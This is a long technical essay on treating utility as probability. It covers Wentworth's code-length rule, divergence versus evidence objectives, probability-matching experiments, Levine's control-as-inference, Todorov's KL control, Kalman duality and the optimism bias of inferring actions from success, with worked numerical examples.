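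Wentworth treats the unlimited case as a limit of finite ones. Let utility be the number of paperclips in a world that holds fewer than n of them, and choose α so that each paperclip saves one bit. The code length for x paperclips is then log₂(2^n − 1) − x, or roughly n − x. With n = 10, a world with nine paperclips takes about 1 bit to encode and an empty one about 10. With n = 1,000, they take about 991 and 1,000. The code length for any given number of paperclips grows without limit as n increases, but the difference between nine and none is always nine bits. Wentworth keeps the differences and accepts an improper distribution, one whose weights add up to infinity.

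Unlimited dislike doesn't cause this problem. If an agent loses one unit of utility per paperclip, then on the same scale P* is 1/2 for no paperclips, 1/4 for one, 1/8 for two and so on, and these probabilities sum to 1. Indifference can cause the problem, though. If every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, the weights are all equal and their sum is infinite.

A maximiser can use an improper distribution because it only compares expected code lengths, but a matcher needs a target frequency for each outcome. In the paperclip example, the probability of every particular number approaches zero as n grows, so there are no frequencies left to match.

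### Comparisons with belief

Adele Lopez suggested in the comments that the result explains the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, a way of exchanging belief for utility without changing an agent's preferences. *Probability is real and value is complex* describes the rotation geometrically. Each event E is an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability P(E) and whose vertical component is P(E)V(E), where V(E) is its expected utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same modest angle changes both the probabilities and the utilities but keeps the order of preference.

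In the essay's example, a traveller thinks they are equally likely to take the left or right path, and the paths have expected utilities of 0.25 and −0.25 respectively. After a rotation of 30 degrees and a rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1, the left path has a probability of 0.43 and an expected utility of 0.97, while the right path has a probability of 0.57 and an expected utility of 0.29. The traveller still goes left, because that path still has the higher expected utility.

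Alex Mennen disputed the connection, because the rotation starts from the agent's beliefs and multiplies them by utility, while Wentworth's construction never refers to beliefs. Mennen is right about the construction. If the builder learned where the lumber was, P_π would change and P* would not, whereas a rotation changes belief and utility together. Both results still show that behaviour alone may not determine which probabilities represent an agent, since it leaves open how to divide preferences between belief and utility under rotation and which value of α to use in Wentworth's rule.

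In his review, Lang compares the result with generative modelling in reverse, since Wentworth's agent moves the world towards a fixed model. Generative modelling and the agent both maximise the average log probability of outcomes under a model, but their results differ. A forecaster's best model matches the data, while the agent ends at an outcome its model makes most probable. Lang also wondered whether an agent could merge prediction and utility by falsely predicting the world it wants and then making the prediction true. He was unsure about the idea, since an agent that aimed only to predict well could sit in a dark room, where everything is easy to predict.

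### Evidence and divergence objectives

Wentworth's expected code length is the evidence objective of Millidge and colleagues with the sign reversed, so his split into two terms is the same as the identity that relates their two objectives:

E[ln P*(x)] = −KL(P_π || P*) − H(P_π),

where the average is over outcomes from P_π. The paper traces information-seeking behaviour to the entropy term, because an agent with a divergence objective keeps its future as broad as it can while still pursuing P*.

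In their simulation with a two-peaked target, the bell curves centred on 1 and 4 had variances of 1 and 0.4. If the curves have equal weight, the narrower one at 4 has the higher peak, with a density of 0.32 compared with 0.20 at 1. A spike at 4 therefore maximises the evidence objective, even though half of the desired probability lies in the other curve. It scores ln 0.32 ≈ −1.15, whereas a perfect match scores about −1.8.

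The evidence objective doesn't limit how narrow the spike becomes, but the spike gets steadily worse on the divergence objective as it narrows. A spike with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.0 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 has about 4.3. Each further tenfold narrowing adds another 2.3, so the best solution for the evidence objective is arbitrarily bad for the divergence objective.

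The paper also builds P* from a reward r, but gets the sign wrong. It sets P* proportional to exp(−r) and says that the observation with the largest reward is the most desired. The minus sign would be correct if r were a cost, but for a reward the formula should be exp(r). With rewards of 1 and 0, the printed version would give the better outcome a probability of 0.27 and the worse one 0.73. Even with the sign corrected, the formula implicitly sets α to 1, so doubling all the rewards would change the behaviour of an agent with a divergence objective.

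### Which distribution would explain probability matching?

If people care about winning, Millidge and colleagues' explanation of probability matching requires them to prefer winning exactly 82% of the time in the 90–10 task. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* that when the options win 70% and 30% of the time, matching wins 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The preferred rate of winning would therefore have to change from task to task.

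An outcome could instead include both the chosen option and whether it won, with P* proportional to e^α for a win and 1 for a loss. In both tasks the two options' results are equally unpredictable, so their entropy favours neither option. The divergence objective then chooses each option in proportion to e^(αp), where p is its chance of winning. Probability matching requires α = 2.12 in the 70–30 task and 2.75 in the 90–10 task. A person with α fixed at 2.12 would choose the 90% option only 84% of the time.

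A single rule can produce matching in every such task only if P* is over the options themselves, with each option's probability equal to its rate of winning. This P* changes whenever the experimenter changes the odds. It is a record of what the person has learned about the task, so it looks more like a belief than a preference.

People also match less reliably than the explanation suggests. Saldana and colleagues paid participants for choosing the correct shape over 240 trials and classified their last 60 choices. With two shapes that were correct 70% and 30% of the time, five of the twenty participants almost always chose the better one, six fell between that and matching, and nine were matching or choosing at random. With three shapes that were correct 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, twelve of twenty almost always chose the best one, and only one person matched. Guinea baboons almost always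 chose the best shape in both tasks when only correct choices earned food.

A divergence objective with the required P* would match three win rates as exactly as two, so it does not predict this change. Saldana and colleagues favour the explanation that people match because they are looking for patterns, and give up sooner when a third option makes the search harder. In support of this, other experiments found that people maximise more often when they know the sequence is random. But the explanation does not account for why people sometimes match even when they see only summary figures and have little opportunity to look for a pattern. It is consistent with Millidge and colleagues' suggestion that matching may come from exploration, but does not require people to prefer a particular mix of outcomes.

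The effect of practice is also hard to explain with a fixed preference. According to *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention*, people move from matching to maximising as they gain feedback and experience. This shift may be limited, since Saldana and colleagues doubled the number of trials and still found only 13 of 39 people maximising in the two-shape task. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching to exploration and to the weight people give to recent results. Other evidence is more favourable to a divergence objective. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction that people seek valuable outcomes while also keeping the entropy of outcomes high. They found that it explained choices in a simple two-option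 task better than utility maximisation did. That result supports a preference for keeping options open, which is a weaker claim than matching, since E[u] + H/α produces this preference at any finite α.

Matching can also arise without anyone preferring it. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of matching in a game with real money, and found that people randomised more in some payoff environments than in others, as evolutionary models predict. In one such model, which Saldana and colleagues describe, only the individuals who choose option a reproduce in 70% of cases, and only those who choose b reproduce in the rest. If a fraction f of the population chooses a and the same option succeeds for everyone in a generation, the average logarithm of population growth is, apart from a constant,

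0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.7. If everyone chose a, the population would die out the first time b was the successful choice. The formula is the forecaster's log-likelihood, with the population's mix of choices in place of the model. Matching here therefore comes from fitting the environment's frequencies, and the divergence takes its arguments in the same order as the forecaster's.

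## How can choosing actions be turned into an inference problem?

So far the heating controller has had one number to set, the fraction of warm hours, but real controllers make many choices in a row. If the boiler can be on or off in each hour, a single day allows 2^24 sequences, or about 17 million. The number of possibilities grows the same way when inferring long chains of hidden states, and statisticians have efficient algorithms for that problem. Control as inference uses these algorithms to choose actions. It adds a variable for success to the model of the world, treats success as already observed, and computes which actions probably led to it.

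### Success as an observation

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) builds the method on a Markov decision process. This has states, actions, a reward r(s_t, a_t) for each step, and transition probabilities p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) that depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose the room is cool and two hours remain. In each hour the controller can heat or idle, and the room is warm in the second hour only if the controller heats in the first. The reward for each hour starts at 0 and drops by 2 if the room is cool and by 1 if the controller heats, so it lies between −3 and 0.

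For each step, the construction adds a binary optimality variable O_t, with

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

A step with reward 0 always counts as a success, and a step with reward −1 counts as one with probability 0.37. As in the breakfast example, the exponential turns sums of rewards into products of probabilities. Rewards can't be positive, because a probability can't exceed 1, but Levine notes that subtracting the largest reward from all of them fixes this without changing the solution. The term "optimal" is imprecise, because a poor action can also count as a success, though less often.

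If all actions are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over whole trajectories τ:

p(τ | O_1 = … = O_T = 1) ∝ [p(s_1) Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)] × exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t)).

The bracket is the probability that the world would respond to the actions as the trajectory describes. The example is deterministic, so the bracket is 1 for every possible trajectory and only the reward matters.

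| First hour | Second hour | Total reward | exp(total reward) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | idle | −3 | 0.050 | 0.53 |
| heat | heat | −4 | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| idle | idle | −4 | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| idle | heat | −5 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The most probable trajectory is also the plan with the highest reward. Heating in the second hour wastes fuel because the warmth comes after the deadline. Adding the first two rows shows that the controller should heat in the first hour with probability 0.73.

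### Backward messages and the soft Bellman equation

For a whole day the table would need 17 million rows. Backward messages avoid this by starting at the last hour. Let β_t(s, a) be the probability of success from step t to the end, given action a in state s, and let β_t(s) be its sum over actions. (Strictly, β_t(s) should be an average, but if every state has the same number of actions, the difference is a constant that cancels.) When action a leads with certainty from s to s′,

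β_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × β_{t+1}(s′).

In the second hour, a warm room has β = e^0 + e^−1 = 1.368 and a cool one has β = e^−2 + e^−3 = 0.185. In the first hour, the value for heating is therefore e^−3 × 1.368 = 0.068 and the value for idling is e^−2 × 0.185 = 0.025. Dividing 0.068 by the sum of the two gives 0.73 again. Each extra hour adds one more round of this arithmetic instead of doubling the table. The same algorithm is used to infer hidden states from a series of observations, and here the optimality variables take the place of those observations.

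Taking logarithms turns the messages into the value functions of reinforcement learning. With Q_t(s, a) = ln β_t(s, a) and V_t(s) = ln β_t(s),

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)).

The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most control theory, uses the maximum over actions in place of the second line. The log of a sum of exponentials is a soft maximum, which approaches the true maximum when one action is much better than the rest. For example, the soft maximum of 0 and −10 is 0.00005, close to the true maximum of 0, while the soft maximum of 0 and 0 is 0.69. The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

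If transitions are random, the soft Bellman equation averages V_{t+1} over the possible next states. Levine gets this average by holding the transition probabilities fixed, because literal conditioning on success would also shift the odds of chance events in the agent's favour. A discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is represented as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step.

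### What the actions maximise

The posterior policy in the example idles in the first hour 27% of the time, although idling is worse. To see what it maximises, let P_π(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under policy π. In a deterministic world this is just the product of the action probabilities. The posterior is exp(Σ r) / Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials in the table. The divergence between them is

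KL(P_π || posterior) = ln Z − E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)))],

where H(π(· | s_t)) is the entropy of the action choice in state s_t. Minimising this divergence means maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the actions, which is the objective of maximum-entropy control. It is also the divergence objective from the earlier sections, with whole trajectories as outcomes and the posterior as P*. The divergence can reach zero because a policy can choose any action probabilities and the world adds no randomness of its own.

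The heating controller has an expected reward of −3.54 and an action entropy of 1.16 nats, which add up to ln Z, about −2.37. The best fixed plan has a higher reward of −3 but no entropy, so its total is lower. Inference therefore solves a slightly different problem from ordinary control, because random behaviour also counts towards its objective.

Dividing every reward by a temperature λ sets that value. This temperature is the reciprocal of the α in Wentworth's rule. The controller heats in the first hour with probability 0.52 at λ = 10, 0.88 at λ = 0.5 and 0.99995 at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary control.

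The entropy term also affects which states the agent heads for. Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left, where it will have two actions with reward 0, or right, where it will have one action with reward 0 and one with reward −10. A reward maximiser is indifferent, since either turn allows a total reward of 0. But the soft values are 0.69 on the left and almost 0 on the right, so a maximum-entropy robot with λ = 1 turns left two times in three. Levine contrasts this with entropy regularisation, a common technique that makes the policy more random in the states it visits but doesn't steer it towards states where it can act randomly without losing much reward. With that technique, the robot would be almost equally likely to turn left or right. Levine says the full objective is also easier to program, because it only requires subtracting ln π(a | s) from the reward. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic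 are learning algorithms built on this objective.

### Paying to change the odds

In KL control, the controller chooses transition probabilities directly instead of choosing actions. Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* starts from the uncontrolled dynamics, the probabilities p(j | i) that a system in state i moves to state j if left alone. The controller can replace these with any probabilities u(j | i), with a penalty of KL(u || p) for the change added to a penalty q(i) for being in state i, except that it can't introduce a transition that the uncontrolled dynamics rule out, because the divergence would be infinite.

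Let v(i) be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from state i onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(i) = q(i) + min_u Σ_j u(j | i) {ln [u(j | i) / p(j | i)] + v(j)}.

Todorov solves the minimisation with calculus, but a change of variable is enough. Define z(j) = exp(−v(j)) and G(i) = Σ_j p(j | i) z(j). Because v(j) = −ln z(j), the sum equals

Σ_j u(j | i) ln [u(j | i) / (p(j | i) z(j))] = KL(u || p z / G) − ln G(i).

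Only the divergence depends on u, and it is zero when

u*(j | i) = p(j | i) z(j) / G(i).

What remains is v(i) = q(i) − ln G(i). Taking the exponential of minus both sides gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p(j | i) z(j).

This equation is linear in z and no longer contains a minimisation. The formula for u* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the uncontrolled dynamics as the prior and z as the likelihood.

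Suppose a system, if left alone, moves to a goal or a pit with probability 0.5 each. The pit has a cost of 2, and the goal and starting state have a cost of 0. Then z is 1 at the goal and e^−2 = 0.135 in the pit, so G = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.568. The optimal controller reaches the goal with probability 0.5 / 0.568 = 0.88, and its expected total cost is −ln 0.568 = 0.57. About 0.33 of this is the control cost of changing the probabilities, and 0.24 is the expected cost from the remaining chance of landing in the pit. The expected total cost would be 1 with no control and ln 2 = 0.69 if the controller made the goal certain.

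Todorov describes the control cost as a set of prices. Before each move, the controller sets a price of ln(u / p) for each possible next state. It pays the price of the state the system reaches, or collects that amount if the price is negative. Here it pays 0.57 if the system reaches the goal and collects 1.43 if it falls into the pit. The pit also has a cost of 2, so the total cost is 0.57 in both cases.

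Because the equation is linear, one can solve large problems by setting z to 1 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. In Todorov's tests on random problems, the number of repetitions didn't grow systematically with the size of the problem. The method can also approximate standard tasks, such as finding shortest paths through a grid. For this task, Todorov let the uncontrolled system move at random and assigned a fixed cost to every step before the destination. Dividing v by this step cost approximates the path length, because the steering cost becomes negligible by comparison as the step cost grows. With a step cost of 50, the rounded answers matched the true lengths exactly, but a much larger step cost would make z too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. In a second grid, with unreliable moves and random costs, the optimal values from an approximating KL problem correlated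 closely with the true ones (R² = 0.986), though Todorov had no proof that the approximation is always this good.

For deterministic systems, KL control and maximum-entropy control can be the same problem. Suppose that every state has K actions, each leading to a different next state, and that the uncontrolled system picks among them uniformly at random. The divergence of a policy π from this uniform choice is ln K − H(π), so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding the entropy, apart from a constant penalty of ln K per step. When transitions are random, the two problems differ, because KL control lets the controller make favorable random outcomes more likely in exchange for a divergence penalty.

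### From one step to whole trajectories

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, apply the same idea to the total cost. If q(τ) is now the probability of a trajectory under the uncontrolled dynamics, p(τ) its probability under control, and R(τ) the sum of its state costs, the controller minimises

C = KL(p || q) + E[R(τ)].

The solution and its cost are

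p*(τ) = q(τ) exp(−R(τ)) / Z and C = −ln Z, where Z = Σ q(τ) exp(−R(τ)).

C is a variational free energy, with q(τ) as the prior, exp(−R(τ)) as the likelihood of success and −ln Z as the surprise of succeeding. Since Z is the average of exp(−R) over the uncontrolled dynamics, one can estimate the optimal cost, −ln Z, by letting the system run freely, without knowing the optimal controller. In the goal-and-pit example, exp(−R) is 1 for half of the runs and 0.135 for the other half, so Z is again 0.568.

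Once control is written as inference on a graph of linked variables, approximate inference algorithms can be applied to it. The best known is belief propagation, which passes messages between neighbouring variables. It is exact when the graph has no loops, as with a single chain of states, but may fail otherwise. Kappen and colleagues tested it on a task that involved moving blocks between stacks arranged in a ring. It found correct plans with four stack locations but failed to converge with more. A slower method that treats clusters of variables together found a correct plan every time.

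They also used a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag worth 10 or each catch a hare worth 2 on their own. Without control, the hunters wander at random over a grid of 25 squares. At a temperature of 10, the penalty for steering is large compared with the rewards, and each hunter goes for a hare. At 0.1, they meet at the stag. In larger groups, the behaviour changed abruptly near a temperature of 1, much as a physical system changes phase.

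If the state varies continuously, KL control ties the penalty on effort to the noise in the system. The divergence between two bell curves with the same variance ν and means that differ by u is u² / (2ν). The penalty for pushing the system therefore grows with the square of the push, and is smaller where the system is noisier. If a motor is both noisy and expensive to run, no choice of uncontrolled dynamics gives the right penalty. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems fall outside the class KL control covers. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) enlarges this class by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a special case.

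### The duality of estimation and control

Rudolf Kalman found a link between the two fields in 1960, for systems that are linear. Let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature, and let the controller change it by u each hour, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t. Each hour costs ½(x² + u²). The cost-to-go has the form ½Vx², and the best adjustment is u = −xV / (1 + V), with V taken from the following hour. Working back from the last hour, where V = 1,

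V_t = 1 + V_{t+1} / (1 + V_{t+1}),

which gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, towards 1.618. With many hours left, the controller removes about 62% of the deviation every hour.

Now suppose that someone wants to estimate an outdoor temperature that drifts at random, with variance 1 per hour, using a thermometer whose errors also have variance 1. The Kalman filter combines the previous estimate with each new reading. If Σ is the variance of the estimate just before a reading, then

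Σ_{t+1} = 1 + Σ_t / (1 + Σ_t).

The variance starts at 1 and goes through the same sequence, and the filter eventually corrects 62% of the gap between its estimate and each reading. The controller's recursion runs backward from the deadline, while the filter's runs forward from the first reading. For systems with several variables, transposing the matrices and replacing the cost weights with noise variances makes the two equations match.

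The match between the equations for V and Σ is hard to extend because these equations describe the whole solution only when costs are quadratic and noise is Gaussian. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) instead relates the exponential of the negative cost to a probability. A cost-to-go of ½Vx² then corresponds to a Gaussian in x with variance 1/V, so V should match an inverse variance, or precision. Todorov therefore replaced the usual filter with the information filter, which tracks precision.

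*Active Inference or Control as Inference* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) interprets the new correspondence directly by treating quadratic costs as Gaussian observations. For the temperature controller, this means assuming that a thermometer with error variance 1 will show exactly the target temperature in every remaining hour, and that the controller's adjustments are unknown numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The last reading gives a precision of 1. One hour earlier, the unknown adjustment reduces this to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and that hour's own reading adds 1, giving 1.5. The next value is 1.6, as before. The posterior for the adjustment is a bell curve whose mean is exactly the ordinary optimal control, which is −0.62x when many hours remain.

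Levine points out that this agreement doesn't hold in general. For example, the robot facing a pillar would run straight into it by following the average of a soft policy's directions.

Todorov's duality covers nonlinear, discrete and deterministic systems, but it no longer pairs every control problem with an estimation problem. KL control problems are among those that have a matching estimation problem. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) states that the older duality doesn't extend beyond the linear-quadratic case. That may be too strong, since *What is the Lagrangian for Nonlinear Filtering* (2019) transforms estimation from nonlinear measurements into a control problem and recovers the classical duality as a special case.

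### Planning as inference from Attias to Levine

In the 1980s, decision analysts already used inference to choose actions on diagrams that combine decisions with chance events. Kappen and colleagues explain that this worked for single decisions but became inefficient over many steps, because the calculation has to alternate between summing over chance events and maximising over decisions in the right order.

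Attias introduced planning as inference in 2003. Levine describes the method as similar to the Baum–Welch algorithm, which fits a model of hidden states by passing messages forward and backward through time.

In 2006, Toussaint and Storkey allowed arbitrary rewards, including rewards that depend on the action, and treated the time at which a reward arrives as unknown. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. Wu and Khardon (2022), in *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, explain that the first corresponds to evaluating the current policy and the second to improving it, as in policy iteration, a classic planning method. KL control restricts the form of the costs so that one backward pass gives the optimal controller, without this alternation.

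Toussaint and Storkey also made the probability of success proportional to the reward itself rather than to its exponential. Wu and Khardon use a version in which the probability of success under a plan is proportional to the plan's expected total reward. If all plans are equally probable beforehand, the most probable plan given success is then the one with the highest expected reward, even when chance affects the outcome. But an agent that draws its plan from the posterior, instead of taking the most probable one, can choose a worse plan. If two plans succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the worse one a third of the time.

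In 2010, Ziebart showed how to learn rewards from behaviour. If people act according to a maximum-entropy policy, their choices, including their mistakes, reveal what they value. Ziebart left out the optimality variable and gave each state and action a weight of exp(r), which leads to the same calculations. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), Rawlik and colleagues derived the Bellman equation for stochastic control from variational inference in 2012.

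Levine's tutorial brought these strands into one framework and tied them to deep reinforcement learning. Its main derivation treats the policy as the adjustable part of an approximate posterior whose transition probabilities are fixed at their true values. The evidence lower bound on the log probability of success is then, apart from a constant,

ln p(O_1 = … = O_T = 1) ≥ E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) − ln π(a_t | s_t))].

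The right-hand side is the maximum-entropy objective, so improving the policy is a form of variational inference. In a deterministic world, the best policy makes the two sides equal, as in the two-hour example.

In large problems, the quality of the approximation matters more than the formal equivalence. Wu and Khardon compared algorithms on sixty problems from a planning competition. Exact inference would give the same answer whether it estimated a policy's probability of success and then improved the policy, or assumed success and inferred the actions. Belief propagation performed better with the first approach. Mean field approximations did equally well with both, but never better than the best form of belief propagation and sometimes much worse. Switching to exponential rewards helped the mean field approximations in two of the six types of problem.

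In *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran belief propagation on simulated spiking neurons to solve a standard test called the mountain car. The car's engine is too weak to climb straight to its goal, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope. They specified the goal as a desired future observation, and inference over the coming steps produced this detour without a reward function.

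Each equivalence is exact only under particular assumptions:

| Link | Exact when |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on success gives maximum-entropy control | dynamics are deterministic, all actions are equally probable beforehand, and the policy can take any form |
| The soft Bellman equation gives maximum-entropy control despite chance | transition probabilities stay at their true values |
| Maximum-entropy control gives ordinary control | the temperature approaches zero |
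| KL control is inference over trajectories | the controller can set any next-state odds that the uncontrolled dynamics allow, and pays their KL divergence plus a state cost |
| KL control equals maximum-entropy control | dynamics are deterministic, and the uncontrolled system picks evenly among K actions that lead to different states |
| Kalman's duality between filter and controller | dynamics are linear, costs quadratic and noise Gaussian |
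| The mean of the soft policy is the ordinary optimal control | dynamics are linear, costs are quadratic, and transition probabilities stay at their true values |
| The most probable plan given success has the highest expected reward | success is proportional to total reward, and all plans are equally probable beforehand |
| Belief propagation gives the exact posterior | the graph has no loops |

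## Why does inferring actions from success make an agent overrate luck?

In the two-hour heating example, each action had only one possible result. Suppose instead that an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 3 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action has a mean reward of −3.5, but an agent that infers its action from success takes it about four times out of five.

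### A bad bet with a high chance of success

As before, the probability of success is proportional to exp(r). If both actions are equally probable beforehand, their posterior weights are

safe: e^1 = 2.72

risky: ½e^3 + ½e^−10 = 10.04 + 0.00002 ≈ 10.04.

The risky action therefore has a posterior probability of 10.04 / (10.04 + 2.72) = 0.79. Averaging the rewards before taking the exponential reduces its weight to e^−3.5 = 0.03, while the other action's weight stays at 2.72, so the probability falls to 0.01. The size of the loss barely affects the first calculation. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the posterior would still be 0.79.

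Bayes' rule works correctly here. If an agent tossed a coin to choose its action and then succeeded in this sense, anyone who learned this should be 79% confident that it took the risky action. But an agent choosing an action needs to know which one does better on average, and when chance affects the outcome, that can differ from the action it would infer from success.

Much of the overrating comes from making the probability of success proportional to the exponential of the reward. Wu and Khardon use a version in which it is proportional to the reward itself. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rewards of −10, 1 and 3 become 0, 0.85 and 1. The safe action then succeeds with probability 0.85 and the risky one with probability 0.5, so the posterior probability of the risky action is 0.37, and the safe action is correctly the more probable one.

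Lowering the temperature brought the heating controller closer to ordinary control, but here it makes things worse. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent almost always takes the risky action. Above about 2.9, the safe action is more probable, but only slightly. The posterior probability of the risky action reaches its minimum of 0.43 at a temperature of about 7.6.

### How the posterior changes the odds

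Success is also evidence about chance events. If the agent took the risky action and succeeded, the posterior probability that it won is

½e^3 / (½e^3 + ½e^−10) = 0.999998,

although the probability of winning was 0.5 beforehand. In general, with V(s′) for the soft value of the next state,

p(s′ | s, a, success) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′)).

The exact posterior thus contains a new policy and new transition probabilities. The agent can adopt the new policy, but the actual transition probabilities stay the same. In the example, the posterior predicts an average reward of 2.57, but an agent that follows the new policy receives an average of −2.54.

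Levine explains the problem as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, at a penalty for departing from the true ones. An identity makes the penalty explicit:

ln E_p[exp V] = max over q of {E_q[V] − KL(q || p)}.

Here p is the true distribution over next states and q is any other. For the risky action, the best q puts almost all its probability on winning. This raises the expected reward from −3.5 to about 3, with a KL penalty of ln 2 = 0.69, so the action has a value of 2.31, compared with 1 for the safe action. KL control solves the problem on the right-hand side, with the sign reversed. Todorov's controller in the goal-and-pit example could improve its odds by accepting a KL penalty, and 2.31 would be the correct value for such a controller, but it is far too high for an agent that can't influence the gamble.

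Over several steps, the same assumption changes how values pass backward from one state to the one before:

exact conditioning: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp V(s′)]

soft Bellman equation: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

The two agree when the next state is certain. The first is higher whenever the possible next states differ in value, and the difference grows with the spread of those values. If V(s′) is normally distributed with variance σ², for example, the difference is σ²/2. Control theorists call the first form a risk-seeking criterion. Levine warns that one very good outcome can dominate it even when other likely outcomes are terrible. A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 20, and nothing otherwise, has a mean reward of 0.00002. Its value under exact conditioning is 6.19, because the penalty for changing such long odds into near-certainty is only ln(1,000,000) = 13.8.

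### Holding the dynamics at their true values

Levine's repair is to approximate the posterior with a family of distributions in which only the policy can vary:

q(τ) = p(s_1) Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) π(a_t | s_t).

In the evidence lower bound, the factors for the first state and the transitions then cancel, which leaves the expected reward and the entropy of the actions. For a single choice the bound is, apart from a constant,

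Σ π(a) {E[r | a] − ln π(a)}.

This equals ln Z − KL(π || π*), where π*(a) = exp(E[r | a]) / Z, so it is highest when π = π*. The expectation is now inside the exponential, and the risky action gets a probability of 0.01. Repeating the calculation backward from the final time step gives the soft Bellman equation.

The repaired answer is a poor approximation to the posterior. The log of the exact total weight is ln 12.76 = 2.55, and the restricted family can reach at most ln 2.75 = 1.01. The gap of 1.54 nats is the divergence from the repaired distribution to the exact posterior. Statisticians usually take a large gap as a reason to try a more flexible family. Here, a family that let the transition probabilities vary would close the gap, but it would also bring back the preference for the risky action, so the more accurate approximation would lead the agent to make worse decisions.

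Levine first fixes the dynamics by changing the objective directly, which he admits is a somewhat unsatisfying departure from probabilistic graphical models. Presenting this as variational inference restores the connection, but the requirement that the dynamics stay fixed still has to come from outside the model. The inference algorithm treats an action and a coin toss alike as unknown variables, and nothing in the probabilities indicates that the agent can choose only the action.

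### Which type of inference is planning?

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different computations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare them by writing each as the same variational problem with a different entropy term. Let R be the total reward and q any distribution over states and actions. Each type of inference maximises

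(1/κ) {E_q[κR + ln p(states | actions)] + entropy term}.

The number κ > 0 multiplies the rewards, as 1/λ did in the previous section. If the first state is known, the entropy terms are as follows, where H(a | s) is the average entropy of the action given the state.

| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the sum over all histories | H(s′ \| s, a) + H(a \| s) |
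| Planning | the best policy, averaging over chance | H(s′ \| s, a) |
| Marginal MAP | the best fixed plan, averaging over chance | H(s′ \| s, a) − I(s; a) |
| MAP | the single best history | 0 |

MAP (maximum a posteriori) means choosing the most probable option. I(s; a) is the mutual information between state and action, which is zero if the action does not depend on the state. Compared with planning inference, marginal inference adds a bonus for random actions, marginal MAP adds a penalty for actions that depend on the state, and MAP adds a penalty for random outcomes.

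The penalty in MAP can make an agent too cautious as well as too bold. At κ = 1, the agent takes the risky action because the winning history scores 3 − 0.69 = 2.31. If the gamble instead gives a reward of 3 or 2, both outcomes are better than the safe reward of 1. But at κ = 0.1, the better of these histories scores 3 − 6.93 = −3.93, so the agent takes the safe action.

For planning inference, the log probabilities and the entropy term combine into a divergence, and the objective becomes

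E_q[R] − (1/κ) Σ_t E_q[KL(q(s′ | s, a) || p(s′ | s, a))].

The factor 1/κ sets the penalty for each nat of luck that q assumes. At κ = 1 the risky action is still worth 2.31, and planning inference takes it every time, because it selects the best policy instead of spreading its choices. The value falls to −1.52 at κ = 0.1 and −3.29 at κ = 0.01. As κ approaches zero, the penalty for any change to the odds grows without limit, so q must use the true dynamics and the value approaches −3.5. Planning inference therefore removes the optimism only in this limit, where it becomes a linear program that maximises expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also show that adding an action-entropy bonus in the same limit gives Levine's objective exactly.

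For any κ, the best value under MAP is at most that under marginal MAP, which is at most that under planning inference. Marginal inference gives the highest value. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference coincide. Methods built on different types of inference could therefore all work well on tasks with little randomness.

### Why a plan cannot stand in for a policy

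Chance also matters because an agent can react to it. Suppose a lift takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. The exit is to the left on one floor and to the right on the other, and reaching it is worth 1. A policy that turns according to the floor always succeeds, so it is worth 1. The fixed plans "ride, then turn left" and "ride, then turn right" each succeed half the time, so each is worth 0.5. If a staircase leads to another exit worth 0.6, an agent that compares only fixed plans takes the stairs.

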